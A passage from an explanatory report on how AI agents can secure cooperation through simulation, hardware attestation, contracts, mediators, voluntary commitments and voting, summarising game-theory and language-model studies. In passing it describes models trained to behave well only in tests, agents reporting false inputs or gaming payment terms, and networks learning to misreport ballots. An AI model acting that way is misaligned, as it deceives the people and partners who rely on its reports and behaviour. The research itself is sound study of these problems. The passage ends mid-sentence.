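Simulation helps again if Alice can partially trust the robot. Suppose she can use a safer bank in a country with higher taxes. She and Bob then each gain $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and she loses only $25,000 if it defects. The robot cannot tell which bank she is using. Bob now stops lowering the robot's cooperation rate at 88.2 per cent, because below that Alice would switch to the safer bank and he would earn less. In equilibrium he sends a robot with that rate about 92 per cent of the time and one that always defects the other 8 per cent. Alice sometimes simulates and otherwise uses the safer bank. On average, she gains about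 $3,400 after paying for simulations, and Bob gains about $17,200.

Kovařík and colleagues also prove that simulating a partner that can randomise doesn't help both sides if the partner sees the simulator's move before making its own. This matters for language models because they usually choose their words partly at random, so repeated tests show how often they cooperate but not what they will do next. A buyer can make better use of that information if it can start with a small order, particularly if the seller's agent can't tell that the buyer is being cautious.

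### A small doubt about a commitment

Suppose Bob can commit his robot to an action in advance, and Alice receives a free report of that action. If the report is always right, Bob commits the robot to cooperate, Alice lends, and each gains $20,000. Kyle Bagwell showed in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) that even a tiny error rate can make this kind of arrangement fail.

Suppose the report is wrong one time in a hundred. If Alice is certain that Bob has committed to cooperate, she will treat a report of "defect" as an error and lend anyway. But then Bob can commit to defect and take the $100,000. So there is no equilibrium in which he always commits to cooperate, however small the error rate. If neither randomises, the only equilibrium outcome is that Alice walks out, just as she would if Bob could not commit.

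Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that there is also an equilibrium in which the players randomise and the outcome is close to the original one, and they gave reasons for expecting players to choose it. In this example, Bob commits to defect about one time in 500. Alice always lends after a good report and lends about 19 per cent of the time after a bad one. Each gains about $19,800 on average, so the noise costs them almost nothing.

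Bob's rare defections give Alice a reason to act on a bad report. An inspector who is already sure what the other side did has no reason to respond to the inspection, and the other side can exploit that.

### Monitoring how a partner learns

An agent that keeps learning may change after any inspection, so its partner may want to monitor how it learns. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* (Clifton and Riché, working draft, 2020) treats the choice of learning algorithm as a game between the agents' owners. Two algorithms are in *learning equilibrium* if neither owner could do better by submitting a different one.

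Clifton and Riché first assume perfect monitoring, in which each agent can check whether its partner's actions match what the agreed algorithm would have produced. The agents' owners agree on a measure of joint welfare, such as the sum of their rewards. Each agent learns to maximise this measure and plays in blocks of many rounds. If its partner departed from the algorithm during the previous block, the agent spends one block learning and applying a punishment, then returns to cooperation. Clifton and Riché prove that this is a learning equilibrium under certain assumptions. One is roughly that no early mistake has permanent effects, which they concede is unrealistic.

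Without perfect monitoring, an agent has to infer from its partner's actions how the partner is learning. Clifton and Riché's agents build two models of the partner. One assumes the partner is learning to maximise joint welfare, and the other fits the partner's recent actions as closely as possible. A statistical test compares the two models on repeated random samples of those actions. If the cooperative model fits them clearly worse, the agent punishes the partner.

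In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two monitoring agents learned to cooperate. When a monitoring agent faced an ordinary self-interested learner, it punished that learner, which led to mutual defection. In the Coin Game, two monitoring agents always took coins of their own colour. Against an ordinary learner, the monitoring agent held down its opponent's score but also scored very low itself.

The test also needed a good deal of tuning. If two routes to a coin were equally good, an agent that expected its partner to take one would count taking the other as defection. Clifton and Riché avoided this by training the agents to keep their choices somewhat random. A richer task would have many more harmless differences of this kind, and an agent that punished all of them would ruin cooperation that both sides wanted.

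### What hardware and cryptography can attest

Several technologies can help to show that a company runs the code it has disclosed, or that it will pay what it has promised. Each attests something narrower than "this agent will cooperate":

| Technology | What it can attest | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cryptographic commitment | A message has not changed since its sender fixed it | Whether the message is true |
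| Proof of computation | A particular model produced a particular output | What the model will produce next |
| Secure hardware | Which code and model are running | What the model will do in a new situation |
| Smart contract | Which payment is locked and what releases it | Whether the facts reported to it are true |

With a cryptographic commitment, the sender publishes a code computed from a secret message and later reveals the message so that anyone can check that the two match. A bidder can use this to fix a bid without showing it to an auctioneer who might exploit it. Fixing their actions this way would not help Bill and Rose, because neither could tell a hidden "defect" from a hidden "cooperate".

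A proof of computation can show, without revealing a model's weights, that a company ran that model. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) reported that such proofs made a model the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, take 10 to 20 times as long to run.

Secure hardware is much faster. A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a chip that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. It can send a signed statement of which code is running inside it. The statement includes a *hash* of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights do. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, cite tests in which running language models inside such an environment on Nvidia's Hopper chips slowed them by at most 7 per cent. They also note that attackers have extracted secrets from these environments by studying timing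 and patterns of memory use. The partner must also trust the chip's manufacturer.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. It can hold deposits like those Bill and Rose might make and pay them out by a fixed rule, but someone has to report who handed over a cap. Sun and colleagues warn that agents may report false inputs. The operators who order transactions can also profit by looking at pending ones and inserting their own first. Some systems skip resource-intensive proofs and rely on catching and fining cheats afterwards, which fails when one act of cheating pays more than the fine.

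For short programs like the copy-matching one, secure hardware would nearly guarantee that a company runs the code it shows. For a learned agent, the hardware can show that the model in the deal is the one that passed the tests, so the owner can't swap it overnight. But it can't show what the model will do with an email unlike any in the tests. An owner might have trained the model to behave well only in tests, and even an honest owner may not know how it will respond.

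A narrower promise is easier to secure. The owner could wrap the model in a short program that sets aside $500 for a supplier and blocks any other use of the money. If hardware attests to the program and the program controls the account, the supplier doesn't have to predict what the model will do.

### When showing more does harm

Inspection may expose information that the other side can exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, imagine two countries disputing territory. The first proposes a division, and if the second rejects it, they go to war. The first country doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer, and a strong opponent will reject it and fight.

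The second country could avoid this by letting inspectors see its army, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Suppose the first country gains 1 from a sneak attack on the weak point and loses 2 from an attack on the other place. If it had to guess, it would lose half a point on average, so it won't attack without an inspection. After an inspection, it could attack and gain 1 for certain. The second country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two may fight a war that both would rather have avoided.

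DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each country adopts a binding device that reveals that country's information only if the other's device commits to the agreed division and to no sneak attack. Otherwise it reveals nothing and punishes the other country. They prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each side at least as much as it could secure against punishment. This includes outcomes where neither side could do better without the other doing worse. The proof assumes that nobody can disclose false information and that each device can identify the other exactly. They also describe programs that achieve nearly the same result by simulating each other, but they consider this degree of transparency and commitment out of reach for current systems.

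Secure hardware might make inspection safer. Schlegel and Sun suggest that an agent running inside it could commit to forgetting what it has seen. A seller could then show the agent valuable information, knowing that the agent will delete it if there is no sale. Similarly, an inspecting agent could report the strength of the army and delete the location of the weak point.

Kovařík and colleagues give a case in which more precise inspection hurts both sides. Suppose Bob uses a robot to deal with Alice and must keep his profits in a password-protected account. If Alice can predict exactly what the robot will do, she can predict the password and steal the money, so Bob refuses to deal with her. If she can learn only the probabilities of the robot's actions, a randomly chosen password is safe and cooperation remains possible.

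Faster inspection can also do harm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing a technology that becomes more likely to cause a disaster as it advances. In one version, each firm would rather stop if its rival also stops, but it learns of the rival's stop only after a delay and suspects that the rival may be a type that never stops. If news is slow, waiting for confirmation means a long period of risky racing, so a firm that moderately trusts its rival may do better to stop at once. Faster news makes waiting less risky. Each firm may then prefer to let the other stop first, and the equilibrium in which both stop early can disappear. It returns only when news is fast enough for a firm that stops to expect its rival to follow almost immediately.

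## Contracts, mediators and voluntary commitments

An agent inspects its partner to learn what the partner will do before anyone acts. Much of this inspection is unnecessary if an outside party is powerful enough to collect a payment from whoever defects, or to act in the players' place. If Bill is playing with Rose, he then has to know what the outside party will do, and Rose's intentions matter much less.

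### A contract and a mediator

Suppose Bill and Rose sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 2 points. If both defect, the payments cancel. The standard payoffs become:

| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Bill cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Bill defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Bill gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever Rose does, so cooperating is dominant. Cooperating was also dominant under the deposit scheme, but a cooperator got 0 if the other player defected. Here the defector's payment makes up that loss. Both have reason to sign, since each gets 2 with the contract and 1 without it.

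The enforcer can even make mistakes. Suppose it charges a defector with probability $d$, wrongly charges a cooperator with probability $f$, and the payment is $t$. Cooperating is better when

$$t\,(d-f) > 1.$$

With a payment of 2, $d$ must exceed $f$ by more than one half, the same margin as when Bill's plan might leak. With a payment of 5, $d$ only has to exceed $f$ by more than one fifth. A larger payment can therefore compensate for poor monitoring, provided a defector can pay it.

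A mediator needs no payments. Suppose its published plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. These are Bill's points:

| | Rose cooperates herself | Rose defects herself | Rose delegates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Bill cooperates himself** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bill defects himself** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Bill delegates** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

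Delegating is at least as good as anything else Bill can do, and strictly better if Rose delegates too. The mediator works much like the copy-matching program, but because a third party runs it, neither player has to read the other's code. The mediator must defect on behalf of a lone delegator, because if it cooperated for anyone who delegated, Rose could get 3 by defecting herself while Bill delegated.

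### Agents that propose contracts

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, gave learning agents contracts of this kind. One of their test games is Cleanup, in which agents eat apples that grow only if a nearby river is clean. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents look for apples and leave the river dirty. An agent can offer a contract to pay another for each polluted square it cleans, and any agent can veto the offer. If all accept, the payments become part of their rewards, so no agent can break the contract.

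They prove that if agents can propose a wide enough range of contracts, every *subgame-perfect equilibrium* produces the highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, each agent's plan is a best response from every point in the game onwards, which rules out empty threats. For example, an agent can't threaten to leave the river dirty if it would clean it once paid. The theorem also assumes that agents accept offers that would benefit them. This assumption is needed because, if all must accept at once and Rose is going to refuse, Bill loses nothing by refusing too.

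The same proof shows that the agent making the offer takes the whole gain. In the cap game, the best total is 4 and Rose gets 1 without a contract. Bill can propose the contract above and charge Rose a signing fee of just under 1. Rose then gets slightly more than 1 and Bill gets almost 3. Christoffersen and colleagues call this clearly unfair in some settings, though it hardly matters if one company owns all the agents.

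### Promises to pay without the other side's consent

Binding payments work less well when players can promise them without the other side's consent. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie proved in *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (2005) that such promises do not always lead to efficient outcomes, even when everyone has full information and contracts cost nothing.

Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, use two drivers heading towards each other to show how a promise of payment can reduce total welfare. If only the first driver swerves, he gets 1 and the second gets 2. If only the second swerves, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. The highest total, 3, requires only the first driver to swerve. But he can promise to pay the second driver 20 if he alone swerves. This promise makes going straight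 his dominant action, so the second driver swerves to avoid a crash. The first driver then gets 2 instead of 1 without paying anything, and the total falls from 3 to 2.

A similar trick can prevent cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a lone defector gets 3.5 instead of 3. Bill promises to pay Rose a ruinous sum if he cooperates, which commits him to defecting. He also promises her slightly more than 1 if she cooperates while he defects. Her best choice is then to cooperate, which gives him nearly 2.5, more than the 2 he would get from mutual cooperation. Rose can't prevent this with promises of her own, since they never leave him worse off. She can use the same trick, so each player can get nearly 2.5. Mutual cooperation yields only 4 in total, which isn't enough to give both of them that much, so no pair of promises makes it an equilibrium.

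With the standard payoffs, the trick earns slightly less than 2. If each player promises the other 1 point for cooperating, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but only because a player who defected would get the same 2 points. Tewolde and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they write that unilateral payments will not achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) are more cautious, citing a proof that a related payment scheme fails in certain versions of the game.

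Geffner and colleagues suggest two repairs. The players could vote on all the promises together, with any one player able to cancel them, or they could make promises in small steps. In their example of small steps, both players get 0 if both choose A, and they get 10 and −3 if both choose B. If they choose differently, each loses 2. The first player promises to give the second 1 point if both choose B, then raises the promise one point at a time to 6, which changes the payoffs for joint B to 4 and 3. After each step, both must agree to continue. If either departs from the plan, they stop and choose A. This threat remains credible because one step is too small to prevent joint A from being an equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues compare this to countries that disarm gradually so that neither is exposed to attack.

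### Propose, accept, act

Some agents have nothing to pay with, or their designers may not want to change their rewards. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, let agents bind their actions instead. Each round has three stages:

1. **Propose.** Each agent announces the action it would take.
2. **Accept.** Each agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to them.
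3. **Act.** If all commit, the system carries out the proposals. If any agent refuses, all of them choose freely.

Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium. Suppose Rose proposes cooperation, refuses to cooperate with a defector, and defects if there is no deal. Bill gets 2 if he does the same. If he proposes defection or refuses the deal, he gets at most 1. He can't accept and then defect, because the system carries out what he proposed. The stages also avoid the problem of commitments that refer to each other, because each agent responds to a proposal it has already seen.

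Zhu and colleagues' training method, *Differentiable Commitment Learning*, takes into account how a proposal affects the other agents' decisions. For a given set of proposals, agent $i$ expects

$$V_i = c\,Q_i(m) + (1-c)\,Q_i(a),$$

where $c$ is the probability that everyone commits, $Q_i(m)$ is what the agent expects if the system carries out the proposals $m$, and $Q_i(a)$ is what it expects from the free choices $a$. Its proposal affects $Q_i(m)$, but also $c$, because the others react to it. An ordinary learner treats the other agents as part of its surroundings and has to discover this reaction by trial and error. The new method calculates how a small change in the proposal would change each partner's probability of accepting, and includes this in the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the agent. A yes-or-no decision has no slope, so training uses a smooth approximation.

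Suppose Rose proposes cooperation and accepts the resulting deal 60 per cent of the time if Bill also proposes cooperation, but 20 per cent of the time if he proposes defection. Without a deal, both defect. If Bill always accepts, he earns an average of 1.6 points by proposing cooperation and 1.4 by proposing defection, so training makes him propose cooperation more often. A LOLA agent takes into account how its partner is about to learn, which is harder to know than how the partner responds to an offer.

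In one variant, training also penalises an agent for proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be with no deal. Zhu and colleagues argue that this doesn't sacrifice self-interest, since agents can still refuse. But a company that trains its agent to win might not want to penalise it for proposals that would harm rivals.

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose and accept cooperation. The alternatives did less well:

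- **Independent learning:** the agents soon settled on mutual defection.
- **Contracts:** agents trained with a method from Christoffersen and colleagues' project also defected, because they did not find a contract that both would accept.
- **Mediators:** a mediator trained to raise the total reward came second. A version that also had to make delegation worthwhile for each agent settled on neither cooperation nor defection.

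Contracting failed here because the agents did not find a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues report high total rewards in their own tests, but Zhu and colleagues note that they did not give their agents a hand-picked set of contracts to choose from.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a repeated game in which no deal for a single round could benefit both players, because one could gain 2 only if the other lost 1. Agents that could commit to several rounds at once learned to take turns, which earned each an average of half a point per round. In a game where players contribute to a common fund, agents trained with the penalty agreed more than 99 per cent of the time in groups of up to ten, though training took 32 hours for ten agents, compared with 4 hours for two.

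In the main version, each agent has access to the others' policies during training. A decentralised version estimates those policies instead, and it also learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, though less smoothly. But its estimates still depend on the other agents' rewards, which rival companies would be unlikely to share.

### Six language models and four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues compared several of these devices using language models that nobody had trained for them. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning, which they count as two models. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, the models played two other games:

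- **Public goods:** each of three players keeps a point or contributes it to a fund, which grows by half and is then shared equally.
- **Traveller's Dilemma:** two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that many points. Otherwise the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Repeated undercutting leads both to 2.

The models played each game without help and under five arrangements. In *repetition*, they had an 80 per cent chance after each round of playing the same partners again, and they saw the last three rounds. In the two *reputation* arrangements, partners changed every round. Under one, models saw only what their new partners had done recently. Under the other, they also saw what those partners' earlier partners had done, and so on. In *mediation* and *contracts*, the models designed mediators or contracts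 themselves and voted on which to use.

Suppose some combination of actions gives every player more than a Nash equilibrium of the original game does. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, fuller records, mediators and contracts each have a subgame-perfect equilibrium with those higher payoffs. Where rounds repeat, this requires another round to be likely enough. In the proofs, everyone follows the better plan, and if anyone deviates, they all return to the original equilibrium. For simple records, the proof establishes only a Nash equilibrium with the higher payoffs, which may depend on threats that nobody would want to carry out.

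The arrangements differed greatly in practice. The figures below are percentage points on a scale where 0 per cent is the players' payoff when everyone defects and 100 per cent is their payoff when everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's Dilemma | Trust game | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **No help** | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| **Fuller records** | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
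| **Simple records** | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| **Repetition** | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| **Mediators** | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| **Contracts** | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Contracts owe their lead mainly to the public goods game. In the trust game, plain repetition did better than either contracts or mediators.

Mediators did worse than contracts partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best action but then chose an action at random to "stay unpredictable". The mediators and contracts that the models proposed were usually sound in the simpler games, and only one good proposal had to win the vote. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for both players to delegate. In public goods, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperating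 at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did.

Contracts also moved points between models. In the public goods game, each player gets 1.5 points if everyone cooperates and 1 if everyone defects. Under contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 and Claude only 0.85. These averages are very uncertain because each combination of models played only three times. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

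### When better-earning models spread

Companies may switch to models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly increasing the share of those that scored well against the current mix. This is the multiplicative weights update, applied to whole models instead of actions. After 1,000 steps, the average score rose from 59 to 99 per cent with repetition, from 70 to nearly 100 per cent with mediators, and from 80 to nearly 100 per cent with contracts. Without any of these mechanisms, it fell from 7 to 2 per cent.

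The same selection pressure has opposite effects because the arrangements change which models earn more. Without any of these arrangements, GPT-4o averaged 0.72 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, less than it would have got if everyone had defected. It often cooperated and the others exploited it, so selection removes it. With a mediator, GPT-4o still earned the least, but this time because it failed to delegate. As it disappears, the remaining models meet partners who delegate more reliably. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen led at first, but lost its lead as the mix of models changed.

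This is encouraging for marketplace designers, but the simulation only changes the shares of six existing models. It does not include a developer who trains a new model to exploit the cooperative ones, as happened when Weis and colleagues trained an agent against a frozen partner.

### Why fuller records did worse

In theory, fuller records should help agents decide whom to trust. Suppose Bill sees that Rose defected against Carl last week. If Carl was a known defector, she may have been punishing him, and Bill should still trust her. Bill can judge this only if he also has Carl's record, and perhaps the records of Carl's partners.

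The models handled these records badly. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, which leaves little room for treating some of those defections as justified punishment. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with those who had no record. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that language models struggle with long histories, or with the nested lists used to present them in the prompts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, scores with fuller records were highest when the records went back two rounds instead of three or four, which fits their explanation but does not establish it. Most of the gap between simple and fuller records comes from the trust game.

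Reputation might work better if it recorded only whether players keep their promises, as Krellner and Han (2025) propose in *Words are not Wind*. Before each Prisoner's Dilemma, two players can publicly promise each other to cooperate, and they do so only if each trusts the other. Observers think well of those who keep such a promise and badly of those who break it. They ignore what players do when there is no joint promise.

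Bill then doesn't need to know Carl's record. Rose's defection counts against her only if she and Carl had made a promise, whatever anyone thinks of Carl, so observers who disagree about Carl can still agree about Rose. If each observer misreads an action 5 per cent of the time, about 95 per cent will think well of someone who keeps promises and 5 per cent of someone who always breaks them. In simulated populations of 100 players where successful strategies spread, this strategy became very common and led to high levels of cooperation. The players needed no court, but Krellner and Han assume that everyone knows which promises were made. Nobody has shown that language models would apply the rule as consistently as the simulated players.

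### What somebody still has to observe and enforce

Defection by everyone remains an equilibrium in all of Tewolde and colleagues' arrangements. With a contract, Bill's signature has no effect unless Rose signs too. With a mediator, if Rose defects instead of delegating, Bill gets 1 whether he defects or delegates. Defection by everyone is also an equilibrium with Zhu and colleagues' proposals, since one refusal cancels the deal. These devices make cooperation possible and remove most of the risk of trying it, but the players still have to adopt them.

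They also need somebody with the right information and powers:

| Device | What somebody must observe | What somebody must be able to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract | Who defected | Collect the payment |
| Mediator | Who delegated | Act for those players, and stop them acting separately |
| Voluntary commitment | What each agent proposed and accepted | Carry out every agent's action |
| Public promise | Who promised and who kept the promise | Link the record to the same agent next time |

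In these experiments, the software enforced agreements perfectly and without reducing the agents' payoffs. In Krellner and Han's simulations, however, observers sometimes misread actions, and players gave up some payoff for each joint promise. In real use, a contract has to define defection in terms that someone can check. Christoffersen and colleagues show that a contract does not always have to specify every action, because the resulting state of the world may reveal who defected. In the game Cleanup, for example, a contract can pay agents for clean squares. But an agent paid for each square it cleans would profit from dirtying the river first, if it could do so unnoticed.

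A mediator's power to act for several parties can also harm outsiders. If two rival sellers let the same program set their prices, the program is a mediator and can keep prices high without a court-enforced contract. The hotel guests in Atlantic City allege something similar, although the hotels could still reject the program's recommendations.

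## Voting among agents that learn to misreport

Agents that want a contract or a mediator must first agree on one. The language models in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments chose one by approval voting, in which each voter approves any number of proposals. Voting lets agents with different objectives reach a single decision, and if somebody then carries out the winning option, no agent can back out. But a voting rule uses only the preferences that voters report, so an agent may get a result it prefers by misreporting its own.

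Voting theorists call such misreporting "manipulation" or "strategic voting", though it involves no fraud. For example, a voter whose favourite has no real chance of winning may vote instead for the better of the two leading candidates.

### One false ranking and the replies to it

Suppose three agents choose among four options by a Borda count. Each agent ranks all four, and an option gets 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and 0 for a fourth. Agent 1 prefers A, then B, C and D. Agents 2 and 3 prefer B, then A, C and D.

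| Ballots | A | B | C | D | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three are sincere | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 | B |
| Agent 1 reports A, C, D, B | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 | A |
| Agent 2 also reports B, C, D, A | 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 | B |
| Agent 3 does the same as Agent 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | B and C tie |

Agent 1 can't give A any more points, since it already ranks A first. But moving B from second place to last takes two points away from B, and A wins 7 to 6. If Agent 2 replies by putting A last, B wins again. Agent 3 has the same reason to reply, and if both put A last, each unaware that the other is doing it, B ties with C, which all three agents actually rank third.

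The agents could promise each other to vote sincerely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, anyone who sees the actions knows who defected. In this vote, publishing every ballot wouldn't show whether Agent 1 kept its promise, because A, C, D, B is also the sincere ballot of an agent that likes B least. A contract that fines Agent 1 for lying can't be enforced unless somebody can establish what it really prefers. For a learned agent, that means finding out what objective its owner gave it and what its training made it pursue. The owner may want to hide the objective and may not know what the agent learned to pursue.

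### What Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved

A different points system would not remove the problem. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that every voting rule has such cases if it meets four conditions:

- **It is deterministic.** The same ballots always produce the same single winner.
- **At least three options can win.** For each of them, some set of ballots elects it.
- **Voters may have any preferences.** The rule has to work for every possible combination of rankings.
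- **It has no dictator.** A dictator is a voter whose favourite wins however the others vote.

Let $f$ be the voting rule, $P_i$ voter $i$'s sincere ballot and $P_{-i}$ everyone else's sincere ballots. The theorem is that for some combination of preferences, some voter $i$ can cast a false ballot $P_i'$ and get an outcome $f(P_i', P_{-i})$ that they prefer to $f(P_i, P_{-i})$. Sincere voting by everyone is then not a Nash equilibrium.

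A voting rule that fails one of the conditions may give agents no reason to misreport. Majority voting between two options is safe, because voting for the option you like less can only help that option. A dictatorship is also safe, as Nokia's *Designing fair elections for intelligent agents* explains, because the dictator gets whatever they ask for and so has no reason to lie.

The theorem guarantees only one combination of preferences under which a voter can gain by misreporting, so it doesn't show how often such combinations occur. Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, used simulations to estimate how often a group of voters could gain by voting insincerely. Of the eight rules tested, instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, was the least vulnerable, and Borda was among the most vulnerable.

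The theorem also leaves open whether a voter can find a false ballot that gets them a better result. John Bartholdi and colleagues observed in 1989 that manipulation is a real threat only if the best false ballot is easy to compute, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026). Many researchers have since studied which voting rules make that ballot hard to compute.

### Neural networks as manipulators

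Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, measured the difficulty of manipulation in another way, by training more than 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to manipulate eight voting methods. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network cast one voter's ballot, and everyone else voted sincerely.

A network received its voter's utility for each candidate and one of six kinds of partial information about the electorate, such as each candidate's number of first-place votes or the *majority matrix*, which shows who would win each head-to-head vote but not by how much. The network gave a probability to every possible ranking (720 of them with six candidates) and submitted the most probable one. Training raised the probability of the rankings that would have been best given the full set of ballots, which the network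 couldn't see. The researchers measured how much the voter gained over sincere voting, as a share of the gap in utility between its most and least preferred candidates.

With two of the three ways of generating preferences, large enough networks that saw only the majority matrix learned to profit by misreporting under all eight voting methods, but the size of the profit varied a great deal. Borda was highly manipulable, and fairly small networks could learn to exploit it. Instant runoff resisted manipulation by networks with limited information, although a manipulator who saw every ballot could exploit it more than some of the other methods.

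The least manipulable methods overall were Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is the narrowest, and Split Cycle, which also uses head-to-head results. Even the best networks could not gain by misreporting under either method when preferences were generated the third way, with voters and candidates as points on a plane and voters preferring candidates near them.

Everyone else voted sincerely in these elections, so the measured gains are those of a lone defector. Holliday and colleagues leave open what happens when all the voters strategise. In the Borda example, a single reply wiped out Agent 1's gain.

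### Language models as voters

A language model needs no special training to vote in an election, because it can read the rules and the other ballots in plain words. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can find a false ballot that elects a winner it prefers to the one its honest ballot would elect. The test uses 600 elections with five voters and three to five options, under plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff and a rule that scores head-to-head wins. The model sees all the other ballots. Depending on the prompt, the researchers ask it to vote by its true preferences, ask it to get the best winner it can, remind it that honest voting is important, or cast it as an expert on voting theory. A program tries every ballot the model could submit, at most 120, so the researchers know exactly which ones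 would get it a better winner. They chose the elections so that manipulation can succeed in half of them.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have published this design and the scores of some simple baselines, but no results for any language model. A ballot drawn at random improves the result in 22.0 per cent of the elections where improvement is possible, so a model must beat that rate to show any skill. The rate is 12.8 per cent for Borda and 29.9 per cent for instant runoff, the opposite order from the networks' results. One likely reason is that many instant-runoff ballots have the same effect, since the lower places often never count, while Borda counts every place. Much of instant runoff's resistance to manipulation therefore seems to come from the manipulator's lack of information.

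*PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) measured how language models vote. In each run, 100 simulated voters with different incomes and opinions chose among seven invented parties. They voted once, saw the totals and voted again. The study measured how concentrated the votes were using the *effective number of candidates*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared vote shares. Two candidates with half the votes each give 2, and an 80–20 split gives about 1.5. The table shows this number before and after the voters saw the totals, for elections with one winner, with four winners but one vote per person, and with five seats shared in proportion to votes.

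| Model | One winner | Four winners | Proportional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.89 → 2.45 | 2.85 → 2.41 | 2.99 → 2.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.61 → 1.48 | 3.93 → 1.70 | 4.84 → 2.44 |
| Qwen3 14B | 4.22 → 2.27 | 3.90 → 3.30 | 4.40 → 2.20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2.59 → 1.80 | 2.50 → 2.68 | 2.95 → 2.15 |

With one winner, the fall looks like ordinary strategic voting, as supporters of weak candidates move to the leaders. However, the prompt had discussed wasted votes, permitted strategic voting and named the likely winner. The other two columns also suggest that strategy doesn't fully explain the fall. With four winners, as many as five candidates can be worth a vote, yet Llama's voters concentrated on the equivalent of fewer than two. Under the proportional rule, voters had less reason to desert a small party and the prompt named no likely winners, but votes still became more concentrated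 with all four models. Some of these voters may have followed the crowd. If so, whoever publishes the poll could steer them without misreporting any preferences.

A model's ballot may also differ from its stated preferences simply because of how the vote is presented. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues found that the votes of two older models, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, changed with the voting method and the order of the options.

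### Training the rule against its manipulators

A designer can try to train a voting rule to withstand agents that learn to exploit it. In *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, Li, Shah and Giusti (2026) built a neural network that acts as the rule. It takes every voter's scores for the candidates and gives each candidate a probability of winning. A second network rewrites a voter's scores to raise that voter's expected utility. They trained the two networks together, so that the rule learned to produce good results for the group even though about a fifth of the voters submitted rewritten scores.

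They then froze the trained rule and trained a fresh manipulator against it. The outcome depended on what the strategic voters knew:

- **Only their own preferences:** the fresh manipulator did no better than the one from the original training.
- **Everyone's preferences:** the group still did better than under a rule that had trained only on sincere votes.
- **The result that sincere voting would have produced:** the fresh manipulator could still exploit the rule to some extent.

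The first result is encouraging, but it shows only that one kind of network failed to find an exploit. The owner of a stronger agent could train it against a published rule for as long as they thought worthwhile, as Weis and colleagues trained an agent to extort a frozen partner.

A learned rule can also be unfair even when it is accurate. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, trained networks to copy established voting rules. The copies were highly accurate but often violated anonymity, the principle that the result should not depend on who cast which ballot. Li and colleagues avoid this by using a network whose output cannot depend on the order of the voters.

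### When voters can keep changing their ballots

In some online polls, people can see the current tally and change their votes. Strategic voters might then go on revising until nobody wants to change. Meir, Polukarov and colleagues, in *Convergence to Equilibria in Plurality Voting*, proved in 2010 that plurality voting, where each voter names one candidate and the most votes win, always settles at a Nash equilibrium if:

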